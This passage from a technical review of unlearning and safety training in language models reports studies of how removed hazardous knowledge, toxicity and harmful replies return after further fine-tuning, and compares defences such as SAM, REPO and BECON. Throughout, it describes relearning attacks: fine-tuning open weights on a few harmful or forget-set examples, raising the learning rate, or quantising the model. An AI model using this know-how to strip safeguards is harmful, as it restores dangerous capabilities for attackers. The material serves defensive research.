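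Liu first taught Qwen2.5-Omni-7B facts about roughly 800 invented people, using spoken questions and written answers. Half of the 2,000 training questions were about private details such as phone numbers and passwords, and half were about harmless matters such as hobbies. Liu then used the unlearning methods to try to remove the private answers. The test used the same questions in different synthetic voices, to check whether the model had merely stopped responding to particular recordings.

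Besides gradient ascent, refusal training and DPO, Liu tried task arithmetic. This method trains a copy of the model on the private facts alone, then subtracts a fraction of the resulting weight change from the model that has to forget. The table compares versions of each method with similar leakage, the share of private questions that the model still answers correctly. The other columns give accuracy on harmless facts about the same people and on a general test of understanding speech and sound. All figures are percentages.

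| Method | Private facts leaked | Harmless facts | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19.5 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.4 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 6.8 | 52.1 | 62.1 |
| Refusal training | 5.9 | 47.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 5.9 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Retrained without the private facts | 0.3 | 65.4 | 59.4 |

Gradient ascent preserved more harmless facts than the other methods, and it did so again when the model had memorised the private facts more thoroughly. It also avoided catastrophic collapse. Liu used very low learning rates, limited the size of the gradients and trained only about 0.14 per cent of the model's weights, all of which would slow the damage. Even so, reducing leakage to 0.7 per cent cut accuracy on harmless facts to 48.9 per cent.

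DPO and refusal training lost accuracy partly because refusals spread to harmless questions about the same people. Training on a retain set of harmless examples during unlearning might have reduced this problem, but none of the methods did so. After DPO or refusal training, the model declined to answer private questions, whereas after gradient ascent or task arithmetic it still tried to answer them and made up false details. The table doesn't show this difference, but declining is safer when the question is dangerous.

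Liu did not test NPO or train on typed questions, and neither *CLEAR* nor Chakraborty and colleagues tested speech. It therefore remains unclear how far text-only preference training changes answers to spoken requests. A developer could test this with little effort by training on typed prompts, converting held-out harmful prompts into speech in several voices, and comparing attack success rates for the typed and spoken versions.

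## Testing whether the effect survives further fine-tuning

A finished model is often trained further. Its developer may add a skill, a customer may adapt it through a fine-tuning service, and anyone can train it if its weights are public. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, point out that fine-tuning therefore threatens unlearning even in closed models. Yet according to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations assume an adversary who can only send prompts.

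### Three kinds of later training

Relearning is the return of suppressed behaviour or knowledge when someone fine-tunes the model again. How much returns depends on the new data. For example, if a developer has used NPO to stop the cookery assistant's insults, further fine-tuning could bring them back.

| New training data | Example | Situation it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Like the forget set | More insults | Someone deliberately removes the safeguards from open weights, or slips bad examples into a fine-tuning service |
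| Related but harmless | Sharp but polite restaurant reviews | A customer adapts the model to a neighbouring subject |
| Unrelated | Arithmetic problems | Routine customisation, or the developer's own later training |

If a model produces insults again after fine-tuning on insults, it may simply have relearned them, but if fine-tuning on arithmetic brings them back, they must still have been in the weights. Tests on unrelated data are therefore better evidence of what unlearning failed to remove, while tests on forget-set data show how much work an attacker would need to do to restore the behaviour.

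Related but harmless data is the least studied of the three. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models recovered knowledge after fine-tuning on examples only implicitly related to the forget set. But the studies below that compare unlearning losses directly used only forget-set data and unrelated tasks. This gap matters because a hospital or chemistry department adapting a model would use related but harmless data.

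### How much comes back

Nguyen and colleagues used NPO with a retain set to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model, and then fine-tuned it on examples from the forget set. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 1 minus the share of correct answers on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, so random guessing gives about 0.75.

NPO raised the score to 0.74. Three passes of relearning lowered it to 0.49, and in another test, relearning on 60 examples lowered it to 0.37. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same model's score before unlearning as 0.36, so the three passes restored about two thirds of what NPO had removed, and the 60 examples restored nearly all of it. Zephyr's share of correct answers fell from 64 per cent to 26 per cent after NPO, then rose to 63 per cent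 after training on 60 examples.

Sixty passages are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the test questions, so the model probably still had the knowledge, and the new training made it usable again.

These figures concern knowledge, not behaviour, so they don't predict how fast unsafe behaviour would return. They are a reason to test whether it returns in the same way.

### NPO against gradient difference and RMU

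To compare methods that start from different scores, it helps to calculate the share of the unlearning that later training reverses:

share lost = (score after unlearning − score after fine-tuning) / (score after unlearning − original score)

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) ran the same relearning tests on Zephyr-7B after NPO, gradient difference and RMU, averaging over five random choices of examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with RMU, and also fine-tuned the unlearned models on six unrelated tasks, including arithmetic, news classification and spotting paraphrases. The table gives the share lost in per cent, calculated from their published scores using 0.36 as the original score throughout.

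| Later training | Study | NPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 forget-set examples | Fan, Jia and colleagues | 45 | 76 | 90 |
| 40 forget-set examples | Fan, Jia and colleagues | 92 | 97 | 97 |
| 60 forget-set examples | Fan, Jia and colleagues | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 forget-set examples | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 94 | – | 100 |
| Six unrelated tasks, average | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 31 | – | 81 |

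The comparison between NPO and gradient difference is unusually fair because, after unlearning, the two models had almost the same unlearning score (0.74 and 0.73) and almost the same accuracy on MMLU (44 and 43 per cent). NPO lasted only slightly longer under further fine-tuning. Its score was 0.39 after 40 examples, below the 0.45 that gradient difference had after 20. Needing fewer than 20 extra examples to bring NPO down to the same score is no obstacle for an attacker who has the weights.

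Repeating the same few examples also led to relearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues found that three passes through 20 examples lowered NPO's score to 0.37, whereas Nguyen and colleagues still measured 0.49 after three passes. The speed of relearning evidently depends on the details of the run, so a single figure for how long a method's effect lasts would be misleading.

Fan, Jia and colleagues suggest that RMU was weak because it changed only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. This explanation is plausible for Zephyr, but RMU held up much better in other models.

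The figures for unrelated tasks may understate the final loss, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged scores from three points during fine-tuning. Their NPO run also had a weak effect, with an unlearning score of 0.52 against RMU's 0.68, so the percentage reversed is sensitive to rounding. With Llama-3-8B, NPO initially had a stronger effect, raising the score from 0.28 to 0.73, and fine-tuning on the six tasks reversed about 27 per cent of that increase. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks therefore removed part of NPO's effect in both models, while a small amount of forget-set data removed almost all of it in Zephyr.

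Even fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore a model's recall of exact text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used NPO to stop a model from reproducing BBC news articles, which lowered its score for verbatim recall from 58.4 to 2.5. They then fine-tuned it on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the score returned to 57.3. The puzzles don't contain the articles, so the model must have retained the text after NPO.

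### Twelve methods in one benchmark

The widest comparison is a benchmark study that first appeared in October 2025 and carries the date of its conference. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve methods to the biology part of WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sort the methods into three families:

- **Divergence-driven methods** lower the probability of the forget-set text. The family includes gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO.
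- **Representation methods** disrupt the model's internal states. Examples are RMU and representation rerouting.
- **Refusal-based methods** train the model to decline. They include DPO with a refusal preferred, ELM, which imitates the model's own answers when a prompt tells it to act as a novice, and IDK+AP, which combines refusal training with a term that protects ordinary answers.

The remaining four are versions of NPO and RMU with additions meant to make the removal last.

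After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model either on the forget set or on one of three unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning on the forget set undid more of the unlearning, although it used only a twentieth as many examples. Among the methods without special protection, divergence-driven methods generally resisted this relearning better than RMU, representation rerouting, ELM and DPO. RMU held up better than NPO when models were fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, reversing their order on the forget set.

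The reversal is clearest in a second experiment, which used the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions the model answered correctly, so lower figures mean more of the unlearning survived.

| Stage | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| After arithmetic problems | 60 | 32 |
| After judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70 | 35 |
| After judging the mood of film reviews | 53 | 36 |
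| After relearning on the forget set | 69 | 79 |

Here, unrelated training barely affected RMU, while training on one harmless task reversed NPO's unlearning as thoroughly as training on the forget set did. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr, however, RMU lost nearly all of its unlearning effect.

The two studies share several researchers, so a simple disagreement about how to run the methods is unlikely. The studies used different models and different amounts of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained until performance on the new task levelled off, while the benchmark used a fixed number of steps. Neither study varied the model and the amount of training separately. Neither result is a sound basis for choosing between NPO and RMU, and a developer would do better to test both on the model in question.

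Results differed between preference losses. DPO held up best of the refusal-based methods on unrelated tasks but had no consistent advantage under relearning. IDK+AP ranked above DPO when the researchers combined the results for relearning, unrelated tasks and jailbreaks. That ranking is based on how far each method fell from its own starting point, so it favours methods that removed little to begin with.

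For knowledge removal, there is direct evidence that NPO withstands relearning slightly better than gradient difference and generally better than DPO. None of the twelve methods is plain refusal training or plain gradient ascent, so whether NPO also withstands relearning better than ordinary refusal training remains open.

Users of open models also change the weights by storing them at lower precision to save memory. In the benchmark, 4-bit storage raised an NPO model's score for recalling facts from the Harry Potter books from 2 to 30. Fan, Jia and colleagues measured a score of about 58 before unlearning. The same compression did not change the results on WMDP. A developer who expects people to compress the model can test this in an afternoon.

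### What free answers reveal

A model may score low on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP because it has lost the knowledge, or because it can no longer name an option. In one example from the benchmark study, the models trained with NPO and RMU chose the same wrong letter. When asked to answer freely, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment of text, and the RMU model wrote a sentence that made no sense.

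Fan, Wang and colleagues examined the models' scores for possible next tokens. NPO had reduced the scores of all four option letters to similarly low values, and the highest-scoring tokens belonged to malformed text. RMU had left the scores closer to the originals and changed how the letters ranked.

They therefore added a test with free-form answers. The model being tested first saw two examples of the expected format, and a separate model then judged whether each of its answers implied the correct one. The table shows the percentage that did, for the methods without special protection.

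| Method | Answers that implied the correct one |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 3 |
| NPO | 2 |
| SimNPO | 0 |
| RMU | 16 |
| Representation rerouting | 18 |
| ELM | 38 |
| DPO | 24 |
| IDK+AP | 7 |

By this measure NPO removed far more knowledge than RMU, although the two had similar multiple-choice scores. But gibberish implies nothing, so a broken model gets a perfect score. (The study's text describes DPO as the best refusal-based method on free answers, which doesn't match the table, where IDK+AP is clearly lower.)

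Tests of general ability show that much of NPO's lead came from damage to the model. On Qwen2.5-14B, NPO scored 72 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and RMU scored 76 per cent. But on arithmetic problems, where the model has to write out an answer, NPO scored zero and RMU scored 90 per cent. The NPO model followed instructions correctly only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the RMU model.

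DPO looks better when models are tested with free-form answers. On MMLU it looked no better than the divergence-driven methods, but on arithmetic and instruction-following it stayed close to the original model. When the researchers ranked all twelve methods on removal and general ability together, using both multiple-choice and free-form questions, RMU came first. SimNPO ranked highest among the divergence-driven methods, and DPO ranked highest among the refusal-based ones.

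Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained with the divergence-driven methods resist jailbreaks partly because they can no longer write properly. These models may resist relearning for the same reason, since they have to recover their grammar before they can explain anything. Damaged output may also account for some of the recovery after unrelated training. If NPO lowered a test score by suppressing the option letters rather than changing the model's knowledge, training on any subject could raise the score again by restoring normal answers.

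### Why suppressed text returns

A model can become unlikely to give an answer while still being able to produce it, and training that starts from a working model tends to reach a solution of this kind close to the original weights.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced this in GPT-2 medium, a small and old language model, which they trained with DPO to write less toxic text. Their account depends on how a feed-forward layer works. The layer adds a sum of vectors to the model's internal state x, one for each neuron i:

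output = sum of mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The key kᵢ determines which internal states activate the neuron, the value vᵢ is the direction that the neuron adds, and the function f is close to zero when its input is negative. For example, a neuron in the cookery assistant might have the key (1, 0) and a value that makes "hopeless" more likely. The sunken cake produces the state (2, 1), so the dot product of the key and the state is 2 and the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift the state by (−3, 0), the dot product becomes −1 and the neuron is almost inactive, even though its key and value haven't changed.

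The researchers first trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal states with 94 per cent accuracy. They then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these vectors corresponded to swearing and insults when translated into words.

DPO cut the model's average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. But every set of weights, including the toxic neurons, stayed almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the internal state reaching the toxic neurons. This shift kept the state away from their keys, so the neurons were less active.

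To check the explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the quality of the model's ordinary text did not suffer. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

Later work kept the conclusion but revised much of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three larger models, and set the activity of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to the levels found after DPO. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's improvement in GPT-2, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, and only about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

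The rest came from small changes in activity across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the internal state away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it towards that direction. Both effects were large in total, and the difference between them was the reduction in toxicity. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity had values pointing away from it and became more active.

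Yang and colleagues then copied over the activity of all the neurons whose changes had helped. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. The test is somewhat generous because it leaves out the neurons whose changes had increased toxicity, but it supports the main claim that toxic neurons explain only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity.

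Both studies found that the model's weights hardly change. If the suppression in larger models depends on a narrow balance of many small effects, later fine-tuning could disrupt it without changing any component specific to toxicity. This is an inference, because neither group fine-tuned its models afterwards, and it extends from DPO to NPO only by analogy. The two losses use the same reference model, but an NPO run that destroys a model's ability to do arithmetic has clearly changed the model more than slightly.

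Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the weights. They treated the weight changes from unlearning and from later fine-tuning as two vectors. After NPO, the cosine between them was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the change NPO had made. If the two vectors had been the same length, fine-tuning would have cancelled 41 per cent of NPO's change. This result does little to explain the reversal, but it shows that harmless training can work against unlearning.

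The NPO loss suggests a further weakness. Its updates shrink as an answer becomes less probable, which protects the model from collapse but would also make the suppression easier to undo. In the earlier worked example, with β at 0.1, gradient ascent lowered an answer's log-probability by 100 in 1,000 steps, while NPO lowered it by only about 29. Ordinary training on the same answer makes its largest updates when the answer is improbable. At the same step size, it would reverse NPO's reduction in roughly 300 steps and gradient ascent's in 1,000.

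Fan, Jia and colleagues found the opposite, that NPO's effect lasted longer than gradient difference's. The example treats each answer separately, but a real model's answers share most of the network, so durability probably depends more on how the suppression is spread across the weights than on how far one answer's probability has fallen.

### When the behaviour itself is at stake

In the studies considered here, the tests on unsafe answers concern refusal training. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then simulated a customer fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, mostly arithmetic problems. In some runs they replaced part of the arithmetic with harmful questions and answers. They then asked the model 699 malicious questions and used a classifier to count the harmful replies.

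| Harmful examples among the 1,000 | Harmful replies, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 15.6 |
| 200 | 23.9 |
| 250 | 27.9 |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic alone left the model almost entirely safe, but when fifty examples (one in twenty) were harmful, it gave harmful replies to about one question in nine. The subject of the harmless examples also mattered. With 200 harmful examples and film reviews as the rest of the data, the rate was 36.3 per cent. Gemma-2-9B did worse, at 32.1 per cent with arithmetic and 40.8 per cent with film reviews, while Qwen-2-7B did better with arithmetic, at 14.5 per cent.

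These results differ from those on knowledge in two ways. Harmless customisation did little damage here, whereas it restored a good deal of WMDP knowledge after NPO. Harmful examples also brought the behaviour back gradually, though they made up only a small part of the data. These differences don't show that refusal training lasts longer than NPO, because the tests measured different things in different models. Nguyen and colleagues tested NPO only on biology questions and used neither NPO nor DPO in this experiment.

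None of these studies uses NPO to stop a model's unsafe answers, fine-tunes the model again, and counts the unsafe answers that return, so developers lack the comparison with refusal training that they most need. Further fine-tuning may easily bring harmful answers back after refusal training, which doesn't directly make them less likely, as NPO does. But research on DPO suggests that reducing their likelihood in this way can leave the mechanisms that produce them intact.

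### Teaching a safe text model to see

Developers usually build a vision-language model by fine-tuning a finished text model on pictures with questions and answers, a step known as visual instruction tuning. This exposes the text model's safeguards to further fine-tuning, on a larger scale than most customers would attempt.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the VLGuard dataset, gives two causes for the damage. The picture data contained some harmful examples, and the training also made the language model forget its earlier safety training. The first cause resembles relearning on forget-set data, and the second resembles fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Filtering harmful examples out of the picture data would address only the first cause.

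The safeguards in this work came from ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show how NPO would fare. The studies of transfer from text to images don't show this either, because they unlearned unsafe answers in models that could already take images. Developers who can choose the order should add image input before unlearning. Those who start with a text model that has already been through unlearning should test the finished system with both typed requests and images before drawing conclusions about its safety.

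### A test worth running

The missing comparison would take little extra work. A developer who has completed a run like the illustrative one described earlier already has harmful test prompts, a judge and a trained model. The developer would still need to prepare a second copy of the original model by refusal training alone, with a similar attack success rate, and then fine-tune both trained copies and the original on the same new data.

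The original model serves as a control. Customisation can change how often any model gives unsafe answers, so without the control a developer could blame the unlearning for a change that would have happened anyway. Wang, Zhang and colleagues included one, and its WMDP score barely changed, which makes their results easy to interpret.

The new data should match how people will use the model. For a closed model with a fine-tuning service, that means typical customer data, with and without a small share of harmful examples. A specialist product should be tested with harmless data from its own field, which the comparisons above leave out. Before an open-weight release, a trusted team should also try to make the model relearn the unsafe behaviour from data like the forget set, and train for longer than seems necessary, since an attacker can choose when to stop.

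The formula for the share lost also works for attack success rates. Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of the prompts, the NPO copy to 4 per cent, and the same copy to 27 per cent after customisation. Customisation has then removed half of the effect. If the NPO copy produced a lot of gibberish before customisation and fluent text afterwards, part of its early safety came from damage to its ability to write. The developer should therefore count gibberish replies at both stages before comparing it with the copy that learned to refuse.

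## Training so that the removal lasts

After unlearning, a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned an ability and still relearn that ability quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's token probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

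NPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so a model that never had an ability and one that has stopped showing it can have the same loss. The same is true of gradient ascent, DPO and refusal training. To make the removal last, a developer has to add something that acts on the weights or the internal states, or repair the model after later training.

### Flatter solutions

Relearning begins with small changes to the weights. If the forget loss rises steeply around the unlearned model, a short fine-tuning run can undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique originally meant to help models generalise, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Fan, Jia and colleagues combine it with NPO:

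minimise over θ: [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_NPO(θ + δ) ] + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for a change that an attacker might make to them, and ρ for the largest change considered. At each step, the training program estimates the most damaging small change by moving a distance ρ along the gradient of the NPO loss. It computes the gradient again at that point and uses it to update the original weights. This is roughly the same as minimising

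L_NPO + ρ × ‖gradient of L_NPO‖

so training favours places where the loss is nearly level. With ρ at 0.01, the value they used, a gradient of length 20 lets the loss rise by about 0.2 within the allowed distance, while a gradient of length 2 lets it rise by only 0.02. A ρ of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

They tested this on the biology questions that Zephyr-7B had unlearned. The table gives the percentage of the unlearning that relearning reversed, calculated as in the previous section. Weight averaging, which averages copies of the model from different points in training, finds flatter solutions with less compute.

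| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, one pass | 45 | 11 | 13 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 97 | 39 | 82 |
| 40 examples, one pass | 92 | 63 | 76 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 97 | 76 | 89 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) helped in every test, but it lowered MMLU scores by about two points, and training on 60 examples still reversed three quarters of the unlearning. SAM also helped against fine-tuning on three unrelated datasets and an improved version of the GCG jailbreak.

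Some of this benefit may come from stronger suppression rather than flatness. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by NPO's weight. Training can shrink that product by making log p less sensitive to changes in the model's parameters, which should make the removal last. It can also shrink NPO's weight by lowering r, which only makes the unwanted answer less likely. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

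SAM has done less well in harder tests. In Lee, Foote and colleagues' language and arithmetic experiments, its effect weakened considerably over 500 steps of relearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, fine-tuned models on 80 per cent of the forget set and found that SAM's gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. Researchers have continued to build on the idea, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies it to hallucinations in multimodal models.

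### Simpler optimisers

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the NPO loss and changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into weight updates. Their most durable results came from one that never computes a gradient. It shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

estimated gradient = average over u of [ (L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)) / 2μ ] × u

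where μ is the size of the shift. On average, this equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, meaning the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. SAM prepares the model for the worst small change, and this method prepares it for a typical one.

The estimates are noisy, so the method alone unlearned less well at first and did more damage to what the model should have kept. Lang and colleagues therefore alternated it with the usual optimiser, Adam, for example in blocks of 20 steps, and finished with the gradient-free method. In two tests with NPO, unlearning with this hybrid held up better under relearning than unlearning with Adam or SAM. One test used 100 steps of relearning on the Harry Potter books, and the other used repeated passes through 40 WMDP examples. After many passes on WMDP, the gradient-free method alone did even better than the hybrid. Part of that advantage could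 come from damage to the model, since a model that has lost general ability may also relearn more slowly.

Another simplification, keeping only the sign of each update, helped when the researchers stored the model at 4-bit precision but only occasionally helped against relearning. They suggest that rounding the updates makes the model tolerate small weight changes, but it isn't clear why it would, because the optimiser doesn't round the finished weights.

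Neither test is as demanding as fine-tuning on most of the forget set. But Lang and colleagues report that the hybrid adds no running time, so it is easy to add to a trial of NPO.

### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, change the model's internal states directly. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. For the cookery assistant, the prompt about the sunken cake would come with "You probably opened the oven too early" and "You are hopeless". Training works as follows:

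1. The model reads the prompt with each answer, and the program records the internal state at every token, just before the model converts it into scores for the next token.
2. A small classifier learns to tell from a single state whether it came from the toxic or the harmless text.
3. The language model learns to make the classifier fail. The program does this by reversing the sign of the gradient that passes from the classifier into the model.
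4. On the harmless text, a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of the reference model.

The language model minimises

α × L_retain − (1 − α) × L_classifier

where L_retain is the penalty, L_classifier is the classifier's prediction loss, and α sets the balance between them. The next-token scores are a linear function of the final internal state. If the state partway through an insult matches the state partway through a polite answer, the model should continue in the same way from both. Despite its name, REPO has no term that compares the probabilities of the two answers, as DPO does.

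The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 1, on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Before unlearning, GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 and Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
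| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2 medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

Unlike the WMDP studies, this one removes an unsafe behaviour with NPO and then measures how much of it returns. In GPT-2, ten toxic examples reversed 52 per cent of NPO's effect, 46 per cent of DPO's and 29 per cent of REPO's. The Gemma results are of little use for judging NPO, because it barely worked in that model. On prompts from the training dataset, it raised Gemma's toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.247. DPO is a fairer comparison with REPO in Gemma, where DPO lost 25 per cent of its effect and REPO lost 15 per cent.

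Fine-tuning on harmless data reversed only about 5 per cent of NPO's effect in GPT-2, far less than it restored in the studies of hazardous knowledge. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because the harmless examples came from the retain set and so gave the model more practice in writing inoffensive text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found on TOFU that a model can appear to withstand fine-tuning on retain data and still recover most of the forgotten content once the attacker also has forget data. A mixture of retain and forget data brought back the most for every method, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used the two separately.

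"Erasure" also overstates the result in GPT-2. For each layer, the researchers found the average direction in which unlearning had shifted the internal states, and removed that direction while the model was running. Toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.308 without further training, so GPT-2 had kept a good part of its ability to write toxic text. The same procedure had almost no effect on Gemma. REPO's evidence against relearning comes from short fine-tuning runs on three small, old models (GPT-2 small and the two in the table). No published test has measured how REPO affects a current chat model's answers to harmful requests.

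### Directions that relearning reaches last

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so fast. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a model's internal states vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the states along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Unlearning changed the states little along the minor directions, but relearning reversed a much smaller share of that change.

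Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share recovered along direction k after T steps of relearning as

1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning that has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the first has reversed only about 2 per cent along the second. By this formula alone, an attacker with 100 times as many steps would catch up. Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor directions stay hard to recover even then, because the contributions of different examples cancel out.

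Their method, minor component unlearning, removes the average state and the most dominant directions from the internal states before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss can act only on what is left. They applied it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of feed-forward layers to stop resembling the originals. They also used an existing filter that removes dominant directions from the gradients.

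The test was harder than most. They unlearned the whole forget set, fine-tuned the model on 80 per cent of it, and tested it on the other 20 per cent, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. Recovery on those questions therefore suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology, and guessing would score about 25.

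| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, fine-tuned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking, gradient filter | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking, gradient filter, minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The new method hardly helped RMU on its own. Most of the durability came from the gradient filter, and minor component unlearning improved it further. With both, the model scored only slightly above guessing after fine-tuning, and its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original.

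NPO can't use minor component unlearning directly because NPO's loss contains no internal states. The gradient filter doesn't need them, so it is the more promising part to combine with NPO. All of these results concern knowledge, so it is still unknown whether the filter would also help with unsafe answers.

### Making harmful training slow

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful text minimises the prediction loss on that text. Nguyen and colleagues try to make this loss hard to minimise with BECON, a method that adds two kinds of term to the unlearning loss.

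The plateau term takes a small step in the direction that an attacker's training would take and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss. For a step of length ρ, the penalty is approximately

ρ × ‖gradient of the prediction loss on harmful text‖

The plateau term resembles SAM, but it penalises the gradient that the attacker will use instead of the gradient of the NPO loss. This matters because the NPO gradient shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes rare, whereas the attacker's gradient need not.

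The other terms make the curvature of the harmful loss uneven. When a loss curves sharply in one direction and gently in another, gradient descent must take steps small enough for the sharp direction, so it progresses slowly along the gentle one. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. In a simple convex problem, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by at most 1 − 1/κ. After 100 steps, the squared distance is at most 0.003 per cent of its starting value if κ is 10, and at most 90 per cent if κ is 1,000. These are only upper limits, so training can still be fast when κ is large, which is why Nguyen and colleagues added the plateau term. When they added the terms to refusal training, the plateau term had a larger effect than the curvature terms, and using both worked best.

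With NPO on Zephyr, BECON kept the unlearning score at 0.74 after three passes of relearning, while plain NPO's score fell to 0.49. After relearning on 60 examples, the scores were 0.64 with BECON and 0.37 without it. Fan, Jia and colleagues' SAM version started from the same score and scored 0.45 after 60 examples, which suggests that BECON is stronger. However, these results come from separate studies, and Nguyen and colleagues did not include SAM in theirs.

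They ran their hardest tests only on a version of BECON that uses refusal training in place of NPO. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples and measured the percentage of harmful replies. RepNoise is an earlier defence that disrupts internal representations of harmful text.

| Passes through the harmful data | BECON | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 27.5 | 15.7 |
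| 50 | 50.2 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 55.8 |

An attacker can also raise the learning rate instead of adding passes. With five passes, raising it from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased BECON's harmful replies from 1.0 to 34.3 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. One reason may be that their theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the simulated attacker used AdamW, which rescales small gradients and so undoes some of the slowing.

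BECON looks better when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples. When 5 per cent of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, BECON models gave harmful replies 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 per cent after refusal training. When 25 per cent were harmful, the rates were 7.1 and 27.9 per cent. The BECON models also learned the customer's arithmetic task better, solving about 16 per cent of the test problems, compared with 11 or 12 per cent after refusal training. In the open-weight experiments, however, the BECON model scored about four to five points lower than an unprotected model on two reasoning tests and learned arithmetic slightly less well.

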